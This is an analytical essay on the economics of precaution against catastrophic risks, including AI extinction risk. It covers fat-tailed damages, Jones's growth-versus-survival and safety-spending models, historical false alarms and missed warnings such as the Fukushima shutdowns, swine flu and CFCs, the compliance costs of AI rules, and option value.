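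To estimate a, Nordhaus studied ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most estimates were near 4, but the estimate for falls of more than 70% was about 2.4. Nordhaus took 3 as representative and concluded that the theorem would need an η of at least 4. This seems to mix two definitions of the exponent, and the threshold should be 3. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) says economists commonly use values of η between 1.5 and 4, so the theorem could hold at the exponent estimated from the worst falls. The data also contain no worldwide collapse, and Weitzman argues that people cannot learn from limited experience how likely one is.

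Nordhaus's better objection is that the theorem does not include the effect of any policy. Even if the expected loss from asteroids were infinite, that would not justify spending money on the worst ones if nobody could deflect them.

Pindyck rejects the idea that an extra unit of consumption can be worth an infinite amount. Zero consumption usually means death, and people place a very large but finite value on avoiding death, so Pindyck caps the worth of an extra unit. In a simple climate model, Pindyck compares a thin-tailed forecast with a fat-tailed one, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. The table uses Pindyck's formulas, with η set to 2, to compare the average worth of an extra unit of consumption with its worth today.

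| Fall in consumption at which the cap applies | Thin-tailed forecast | Fat-tailed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 12 |
| 99% | 13 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 298 |
| No cap | 13 | Infinite |

With the cap at 90%, the thin-tailed forecast justifies slightly more spending than the fat-tailed one. Pindyck concludes that whether a tail is fat does not by itself determine how much to spend. The lower rows support Weitzman, because the spending justified under the fat-tailed forecast grows about 25-fold when the cap rises from 90% to 99.9%.

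For AI, the value placed on avoiding extinction probably matters more than the shape of the tail, since people mostly fear one terrible outcome rather than a series of ever deeper recessions. Pindyck thinks a government can act on such a threat without a theory of fat tails, as long as the threat is close to existential, not too improbable, and can be reduced.

### Trading growth against survival

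Besides spending money, a society could respond to a danger by declining to build the technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% (g) for every year that society uses it, and each year carries a 1% chance (δ) of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Society should keep using AI as long as δ × v is no greater than g. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and people consume about $40,000 a year. The risk in the first year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, while AI adds 10%. As people grow richer, v rises because further consumption matters less to them and each year of life becomes more valuable, and society should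 stop using AI once v exceeds 10.

How long society should continue depends on η. If η is 1, v rises so slowly that society should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption would be 55 times higher and the accumulated chance of extinction would be 33%. If η is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should not start in either case, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

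Jones's other model treats AI as a single gamble. If the gamble succeeds, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption immediately becomes unlimited. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that society should accept.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
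|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so with η at 2 or 3, unlimited consumption is only a little better than fast growth. When η is 1 or less, there is no limit, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get unlimited consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing, and economists mostly use values above 1.

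Longer lives change the answer so much because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. A person can weigh a risk of dying from AI directly against a reduced risk of dying from cancer.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With η at 2 and unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives, because a longer future is at stake. If AI does lengthen lives, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would also live longer.

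Jones says the models cannot be used to decide whether to shut AI down, and the high figures especially depend on debatable assumptions. The calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people think extinction is worse. It also compares only taking the gamble with never taking it. If researchers could reduce the danger first, or find many of the same cures with safer systems, accepting a 29% risk today would be a mistake.

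### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. In the baseline case, there is a 1% chance of extinction within ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. The effectiveness parameter ξ is the share of this removable half that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and its baseline value is 50%.

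With these inputs, optimal spending in Jones's model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. It falls to 7.2% if ξ is 20%, and to 8.3% if the danger is 0.5%. It rises to 29.5% if people also value one future generation as large as the present population. It is zero if the danger is only 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs, but was zero in a third of them. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

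The baseline result conflicts with the calculation at the start of Jones's paper. In that calculation, eliminating a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years, but optimal spending in the model is 15.8% a year to remove only a third of the risk. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption and spending in ten-year periods. With both in years, optimal spending in the baseline falls to zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, optimal spending would be about 8% of GDP a year. The average of 8.1% across the simulations has the same error.

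The case for spending 1% of GDP doesn't require the model. The spending would cost about $850 a person each year, or $8,500 over ten years. At $10 million a life, that is worth paying if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. If the risk over the decade is 1%, the spending has to remove about a twelfth of it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the lower of the median answers was 5%. If that is the risk over the decade, the spending has to remove less than a fiftieth of it. But the superforecasters' 2022 estimate implies a risk of only about 0.05% over the next decade, and removing all of it would not justify the cost unless people also valued future generations.

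The other unknown is how much the spending would reduce the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The earlier breakeven example assumed that a $10 billion rule would halve the risk. With Jones's baseline value of ξ, spending $10 billion a year on research for a decade would reduce it by about 0.1%. These assumptions differ by a factor of several hundred, and there is no data to choose between them. Both could be right, since one is about a rule and the other is about a research budget. A government could learn more by funding safety work in stages and checking what it achieves, although the results may not carry over to stronger models.

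### Several catastrophes at once

Governments face other possible catastrophes besides AI, and if they judge each one separately, they may promise more than they can pay. Pindyck imagines 12 potential catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if considered alone. Preventing all 12 would take 120% of GDP.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that it may be wrong for a society to prevent every catastrophe, even when it could afford to and the benefit of preventing each one exceeds its cost.

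Suppose preventing each of three catastrophes costs a fifth of society's initial income, and people's wellbeing is −1/c, where c is their remaining income and starts at 1. Paying to prevent the first lowers wellbeing by 0.25. The second lowers it by 0.42 and the third by 0.83, because people are already poorer. If preventing each catastrophe adds 0.3 to expected wellbeing, each project is worth funding on its own, but society should fund only one.

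Other dangers can also raise the value of preventing a particular catastrophe. If pandemics and wars are likely to make people poorer, a further loss from AI would hurt them more. Pindyck expects the strain on the budget to outweigh this effect unless there are only a few serious dangers.

Spending on one danger leaves less for others, which matters most when a programme is very expensive. A reporting duty that costs $20 million a year hardly affects what a country can spend on pandemics, but a programme that took 8% of GDP would compete with almost everything else for money. Governments can reduce this competition by choosing measures that work against several dangers. Disease surveillance, for example, would help whether a pandemic began naturally or with advice from an AI model. Governments should also compare programmes before committing large sums, since the first danger to attract public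 attention may not be the one that money can reduce most.

### When the loss is infinite

Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad may see no need for these calculations. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which outweighs every finite benefit. This appears to justify stopping AI however small the danger is.

But a government could not use the argument to choose between precautions. Cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% is better than cutting it to 9%, yet the expected loss is infinite in both cases.

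Benefits might be infinite too. In Jones's model with η at 1 or below, unlimited consumption has infinite value, and the same reasoning then implies that society should build AI unless doom is certain. If both the gain and the loss are infinite, subtracting one from the other gives no answer. Governments in a race may also treat falling behind as an infinite loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) describes rivals who do this and therefore abandon safeguards to move faster. In Tan's model, a catastrophe would hurt both rivals whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to wait, and increasing it does not deter them.

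If a loss is treated as infinite, even the tiniest chance of it outweighs any finite cost. Nordhaus supposes that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Almost any action could conceivably lead to extinction, so officials would be ranking policies by differences in probability that nobody could estimate.

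Advocates can reply that extinction is finitely bad but far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all future generations. A finite value makes comparison possible again, but a large enough one has much the same effect as an infinite one. If the loss is worth 10^30 dollars, a 1 in 10^15 chance of it justifies spending 10^15 dollars, more than the world produces in several years. Officials could ignore all chances below some threshold, but Weitzman objects that such thresholds are arbitrary and that a small, imprecise probability is not zero, and nobody has found a threshold that avoids both problems.

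A risk of several percent can justify large spending without an astronomical value on the future. At $10 million a life, removing a 5% risk of death is worth $500,000 a person, without counting future generations. At $5 million a life, it is still worth $250,000. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is large enough to matter at ordinary values of life. By contrast, removing a 1 in a trillion risk is worth a thousandth of a cent a person at $10 million a life, and only an astronomical value on the future could make it a priority.

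A measure that reduces the danger only slightly is not a bet on a tiny probability like that of an asteroid strike. Lowering every American's risk of death by one in a million is worth $10 a person, or $3.4 billion in total, and safety regulators routinely value reductions of that size. A sceptic can still argue that the danger is much less than 5%, or that the measure would not lower the risk by even one in a million.

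## What unnecessary regulation and missed warnings have cost

A safety programme that turns out to be unnecessary wastes its budget, but a needless rule can cost far more than the government spends on it. Most of the cost falls on other people, some of whom never find out what they lost. Critics and defenders of precaution both cite past cases as evidence, and a few cases, such as ozone depletion, appear on both sides' lists.

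### The costs of a rule that proves needless

Compliance is the easiest cost to measure. Analysts estimate the hours a firm will need, then multiply by an hourly wage and the number of firms. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes how economists did this for risk assessments under California's privacy rules. After talking to people in the industry, they estimated that each firm would need 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to comply, the first year would cost about $354 million. The low estimate was $89 million and differed only in assuming that the rule would cover fewer firms.

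Other costs are harder to pin down.

| Cost | Usual measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Staff hours and fees, multiplied by the number of firms | Much of the data comes from the firms themselves |
| Delayed benefits | Value of a year's use, multiplied by the delay | Nobody knows what the missing product would have done |
| Advantage to large incumbents | Firms entering and leaving the market before and after the rule | Markets become concentrated for other reasons too |
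| Activity moved abroad | Location of laboratories, investment and product launches | Firms also move for tax, talent and capital |
| Lost defensive uses | Harm that the technology would have prevented | Requires the odds of a second danger |
| Rules that outlive their reason | Yearly cost, multiplied by the years between new evidence and repeal | People disagree about when the evidence changed |

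Fixed costs burden small firms most. A €400,000 legal review costs a company with annual sales of €1 billion 0.04% of its revenue, but costs one with sales of €1 million 40%. The EU's data protection law seems to have had a similar effect after it came into force in 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps on the Google Play store left the market and that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have misused people's data, so not every exit was necessarily a loss.

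Losing defensive uses matters most when a technology can protect people as well as harm them. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

### Thierer's case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that people should be able to develop new technologies without asking permission. In a paper abstract reproduced in the Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, he and two colleagues propose letting innovation continue unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and dealing with any other problems later.

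The Mercatus Center, which published the paper, lists among its main points that people have a limited ability to forecast the future of AI and that the harms they fear may never happen. Because AI has uses in so many industries, a broad rule aimed at one danger would also restrict unrelated applications.

In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer also argues that if hypothetical disasters become the basis of policy, many good outcomes can never come about. He thinks people overlook this loss, since nobody campaigns for a medicine that no one has invented. He expects fear of a new technology to fade once people want to use it. He also warns that AI companies may seek rules that keep out competitors, and says American lawmakers rejected that kind of protection in the mid-1990s because it was bad for consumers, investment and innovation.

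As Winter and Bullock describe the position, governments would help industry agree on voluntary standards and would still enforce existing laws. Fraud, for example, remains a crime when someone commits it with a chatbot. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats and would handle specific abuses through targeted laws.

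The case against restricting a technology is strongest where mistakes are small and people can correct them. Trial and error then produces the evidence that regulators lack, whereas a ban stops anyone from learning that the product was safe. Most uses of AI today probably meet these conditions.

Dealing with problems later fails if the first serious problem can't be undone. It is also hard to make a "compelling case" about a harm that has never happened, and the exception for near-term threats leaves out dangers that take years to prepare for. Winter and Bullock share much of Thierer's distrust of early rules, but they compare AI to nuclear fission, where someone can believe that governments over-regulated power stations and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. They conclude that support for a hands-off policy usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become very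 powerful. Thierer could answer that the exception would cover such a system once it existed, but that may be too late because a regulator takes time to build.

Critics also dispute how much rules hold innovation back. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the case for it, but it cites a 2024 article in which the law professor Anu Bradford calls the choice between digital regulation and innovation a false one. Bradford attributes Europe's weak technology sector mainly to fragmented markets, scarce capital and harsh bankruptcy laws. If she is right, another country could adopt Europe's digital rules without losing its large technology firms. The apps that vanished after 2018 suggest that the rules still do some harm.

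### Nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

The Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011 led Germany to close about half of its nuclear capacity, and by May 2012 Japan had stopped all its reactors. These shutdowns may have been over-reactions, meaning that they did more harm than they prevented. They were not strictly false alarms, because three reactors had just melted down.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly the value of lives shortened by air pollution. The study used hourly power plant data to train a model that predicts each plant's output under given market conditions, then compared the actual phase-out with a simulation in which the reactors kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. A 2019 draft of the paper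 had put the cost at about $12 billion. The Washington Examiner article *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its headline figure from that draft, so the figure of 1,100 deaths warrants some caution.

A rough breakeven calculation supports the conclusion that Germany's nuclear phase-out wasn't worth its cost. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had two catastrophic accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten or so reactors that Germany closed would have one such accident every 750 years. To justify spending even €3 billion a year to avoid it, the accident would have to cost more than €2 trillion, over ten times what Japan's government expects to pay for Fukushima. Two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the true rate would have to be about ten times as high to change the conclusion.

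The phase-out still remained popular. Deschenes, one of the study's economists, reports in *Out of phase* (2022) that 81% of Germans supported it in a 2015 survey. He suggests this is because people can picture a nuclear accident but can't trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal plant.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that the higher prices led people to use less electricity, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population. By comparison, 1,232 deaths were attributed to the accident, mostly from the evacuation rather than radiation.

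*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) studied the government's campaigns to save electricity by comparing regions and periods with different targets. Deaths rose mainly on very hot days, as people followed official advice and used less air conditioning. EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, puts the toll at 7,710 premature deaths a year from 2011 to 2015. That is far more than the price study implies, since scaling its result up to the whole country gives about 4,600 deaths over four years. Much of the larger toll may reflect how officials handled the shortage, since they could have urged elderly people to keep their air conditioning on. The earthquake and tsunami also disabled some power plants, so there would have been a shortage even without the shutdown.

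Critics of regulation care most about a broader claim, made by Winter and Bullock, that regulatory barriers to nuclear energy have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. This claim is harder to test. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, attribute much of the industry's decline in the United States to economics. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors because of inflation, expensive borrowing and weak demand. But regulation can itself make reactors slower and more expensive to build, so its effects are hard to separate from those of economics. The German study avoids this difficulty because the reactors it examined had already been built.

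### The 1976 swine flu vaccination and a recording law

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. As far as anyone knew, every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

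The epidemic never came, but about 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme in December. They suspended it because they had found a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The syndrome affected between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than 1 in a million unvaccinated people. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

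By Hansen and Tickner's figures, the programme cost roughly $225 million: over $100 million in federal spending, $24 million from states and local agencies, and about $100 million for the lawsuits that followed. The 1968 influenza pandemic killed 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have halved the economic loss from a similar pandemic, the programme would have broken even at about a 12% chance of one occurring, without counting any deaths prevented. It was a reasonable bet given what scientists believed at the time, and Hansen and Tickner doubt that hindsight shows otherwise.

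Officials handled the bet less well. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes record no real discussion of this, and the head of the programme reportedly thought in private that distribution would take too long. British researchers later infected six volunteers and saw only mild symptoms in four of them, but the programme still went ahead. It did leave the country with a national disease surveillance system.

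The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed in a different way. Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to include a device that blocked copies of copies, and to pay royalties on each machine. But the law did not cover general-purpose computers, and people were soon copying music on those. In 1999 an appeals court held that the law did not cover a portable MP3 player either. Winter and Bullock contrast the law with the government's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think looks better in hindsight. The law probably had a modest direct cost, but it is evidence that legislators can regulate the wrong machines, a mistake that AI rules based on training compute may repeat.

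### Four false alarms out of 88

For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary and received none they thought suitable. For the 2013 sequel, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and assembled 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm.

They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. These are the totals from their full list.

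| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Precaution against one risk created another | 6 |
| True false alarm | 4 |

Swine flu was one of the four. Another was the warning label that American law required on saccharin from 1977. The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, but through a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn to guard against a blight, which returned but did much less damage than expected. American regulators were also slow to approve irradiated food after animal studies in the 1960s suggested harm. Later estimates put the savings from irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry at up to $50 million a year.

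Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence does discredit many complaints, since critics had listed acid rain and ozone depletion as false alarms. But it does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are needless, because the 88 cases were drawn from alleged false alarms rather than from precautionary rules in general. The 32 unsettled cases could also change the result. If a quarter of them proved to be harmless activities that governments had restricted, the number of false alarms would triple.

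The definition also leaves out over-reactions to real dangers. Hansen and Tickner reject the complaint about nuclear power, which is on the list, because critics had ignored waste and construction costs. A precaution against a real hazard can still do more harm than good, as the German nuclear phase-out probably did.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the criteria used in the original version of the count (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) could class a risk as "real" when nobody had shown any harm. This could happen, for instance, if regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions were treated as true values. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration considers generally safe.

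Hansen and Tickner also disagree with Thierer about which mistake regulators tend to make. They think agencies avoid acknowledging dangers because the public would then expect action, remedies may hurt the economy and companies may sue. Both accounts are plausible, and which one fits better probably depends on the agency. A drug regulator gets blamed for approving a harmful drug, while an agency that must prove harm in court before acting has more reason to wait. Hansen and Tickner add that officials can catch over-regulation quickly, but the saccharin label is a poor example, since Congress did not remove it until 2000.

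### Warnings that governments missed or acted on

The European Environment Agency's 2001 report dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain did not ban white asbestos, the last type in common use, until 1999. By then researchers expected past exposure to cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years.

Hardly any false alarm in the 88 cases did damage on that scale. But the 2001 report chose its warnings in hindsight, as Casper and colleagues did with tobacco. The asbestos case is a much stronger argument for acting in the later decades of the delay, when the evidence was plain, than for acting in 1898.

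Governments acted sooner on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Chemists published a warning in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, before anyone had measured the damage. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required a phase-out as the evidence grew and companies developed substitutes.

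In a 2009 simulation by NASA scientists and colleagues, continued growth in CFC use would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. Scientists now expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around then. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that governments can start with a moderate rule and tighten it. But conditions were favourable because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell the replacements.

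In 1974 a group of American scientists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 people at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments suspected of being more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and loosened them substantially within a few years, as experience and new experiments suggested that the early fears had been excessive.

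The guidelines still hindered research while they were in force. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to produce human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination ruined it. Genentech, a new company, succeeded first using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover.

Loosening the rules in stages also tested whether they had been necessary. Laboratories then did the same kinds of work with much less protection, and no epidemic followed. This is a better test than seeing no harm while the precautions are still in place, but it is safe only if an early mistake would be small enough to contain.

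The year-2000 computer bug shows how hard it can be to judge afterwards whether precautions were necessary. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars correcting old software, and little went wrong on 1 January. The repairs may have worked, or much of the money may have been wasted. Countries such as Italy had prepared far less and also had few serious problems, but they used much of the same software, which its makers had already repaired for everyone. Some failures did occur, including a British hospital system that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The bug was real, and some of the spending was probably needless, but the calm outcome is not enough to tell how much.

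No case on either list involved human extinction, and none could have, because no one would have survived to record it. Past cases are therefore little evidence of how often warnings of extinction are true. They are more useful for estimating costs. If nine out of ten warnings of a certain kind were false, acting on all of them would still be worthwhile if heeding each true one averted a loss more than ten times the cost of a precaution. A reporting duty meets that condition much more easily than a ban.

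### What AI rules cost and whether governments can revise them

Estimates of the cost of the EU's AI Act differ widely. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% of development costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost for large general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in each.

These figures differ because they apply to different companies. The 17% figure applies to firms that build high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and have none of the required practices in place, according to CEPS, a Brussels think tank that worked on the study behind it. The Future Society looked at models so expensive to train that the cost of almost any paperwork is a small share of the budget. It made its estimate before legislators had agreed on the final text, and used it to argue for stricter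 rules. Together, the estimates suggest that the Act could burden a small company selling hiring software far more than a frontier developer, although people mostly fear extreme harm from frontier developers.

American state laws on frontier AI avoid some of this problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are not aimed at small developers, and both define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). There appears to be no detailed estimate of their compliance costs. If a company just over the threshold needed twenty extra staff at $300,000 each, it would spend $6 million a year, or about 1.2% of its revenue. The same staff would cost a larger company a smaller share. This weakens Thierer's worry that regulation protects incumbents, at least until legislators lower the threshold.

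Broader state rules cost more because they reach many more businesses. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* reports an official first-year estimate of $835 million for California's privacy rules on automated decisions, falling to between $125 million and $250 million a year afterwards. It criticizes averaging low, middle and high scenarios because this hides how little anyone knows about how many firms are affected. Governments that use AI can also face costs. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* describes one state office that expected to spend about $3.6 million between 2025 and 2028 complying with a proposed law on automated decisions.

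A costly rule does less damage if governments can correct it, but Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are "stickier" than people expect. The European Commission has since tested this by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU rules on AI, data and cybersecurity, in November 2025. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission claimed that the whole package, not just the AI changes, could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traces the proposal to a wider effort to make European companies more competitive by removing unnecessary burdens.

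The Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards, with a delay of at most 16 months, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025). The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the final amendment delayed the duties by 16 months for some systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for others, to 2 August 2028. The amendment also tightened the Act by banning apps that create fake nude images.

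The EU changed a major AI law within two years of its entry into force, which counts against the view that AI rules are impossible to revise. But the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have applied. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid some of the compliance costs, which gave an advantage to those that had waited. SCL had warned in November that the uncertain timing might complicate matters.

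The EU also postponed duties that had not yet taken effect, which is easier than repealing a rule after regulators have built departments around it and companies have learned to profit from it. The duties covered uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where experience can show whether a rule is excessive. A frontier safety rule would be harder to revise based on evidence, because years without a catastrophe would not show whether the rule had been necessary.

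## When to wait: learning, irreversibility and option value

A government can "wait and see" by delaying a rule until it has more evidence that the rule is necessary, or by holding back a technology until it has more evidence that the technology is safe. These policies have opposite effects on developers. The better choice depends mostly on which effects can't be undone and how people would learn the truth about the risk.

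### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wild area. Once the owners build, they cannot restore the wilderness. If they wait a year, they can still build, and they may learn in that time how much people value the wilderness. A comparison of today's expected costs and benefits leaves out this chance to learn, so it makes building look better than it is. *Option value* is the extra value of keeping later choices open while information is still arriving.

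*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk. Option value therefore exists because people can act on what they learn, whereas maximin and ambiguity aversion express an attitude to bad outcomes or unknown odds.

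OECD's *Quasi-option value* says that delay gains nothing when further information cannot resolve policymakers' ignorance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back from irreversible steps applies more widely than economists had recognized, but that it can fail when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

### Rules and lost benefits can be permanent too

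Critics of regulation use the same theory. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* argues that passing a rule resembles making an irreversible investment, because governments rarely repeal rules. A legislature that passes a rule early gives up the option of designing a better one later.

Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, considers policies that may be hard to change. A government should start with less of a policy if it might be unable to scale it back, and with more if it might be unable to strengthen it later. When both are possible, the combined effect could justify starting with either more or less. Frontier AI rules plausibly face both problems, since agencies and incumbent firms may defend existing rules, while an industry that has become rich and indispensable may block new ones. Advice to "keep options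 open" is therefore incomplete without a judgment about which option is more likely to be lost.

Waiting can also cause permanent losses. If a safe technology is delayed by a year, people lose the benefits they would have had in that year, and any patients it would have saved die.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology can be used for up to two periods and has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it yields 10 in each period of use. If it is dangerous, deploying it yields nothing and causes a one-time loss of 100.

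Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. If the government waits one period and then learns whether the technology is safe, it will deploy only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it learns nothing, deploying in the second period would be worth 9 − 10 = −1, so it would never deploy and waiting would be worth 0. With a chance q of learning whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 9q, which is more than 8 only if q exceeds 8/9, or about 89%.

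Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, points out that economists measure option value in two ways, which give very different results in the example. The *quasi-option value* is the value that learning adds to waiting, which is 9 − 0 = 9. The other measure is the value that being able to wait adds to a choice between now and never, which is only 9 − 8 = 1. Information can therefore be very valuable to a government that has already decided to wait, even if it is a weak reason to wait in the first place.

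The threshold also depends heavily on how likely the danger is.

| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Deploy now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait and learn nothing | Chance of learning needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 9.5 | 4.5 | None is high enough |
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 0 | More than 8/9 |
| 20% | −4 | 8 | 0 | Any chance at all |

At 5%, delaying by one period is not worthwhile, even if it would bring certain knowledge. At 20%, deploying now has a negative value, so the government should hold back even if it expects to learn nothing, and any learning is an added benefit.

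These thresholds do not depend on there being only two periods. If a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous and would be useful for ten periods, waiting one period gives up 9 in expected benefits, and learning the truth avoids an expected loss of 10. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of learning is above 9/10. Likewise, a test that never flags a safe technology but misses some dangerous ones must catch more than 90% of the dangerous ones. That is a high standard for AI, because tests before release predict behaviour in use poorly.

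If the harm were extreme, with a loss of 100,000 instead of 100, deploying now at a 10% chance of danger would be a terrible bet, and the government should wait however little it expected to learn. It should then deploy only if the evidence brought the chance of danger below about 1 in 10,000. A pause that reduced the chance from 10% to 1% would be a great scientific success but would still not justify deployment. The government could therefore learn a lot and still be unable to approve deployment, which the usual phrase "wait until we know more" obscures.

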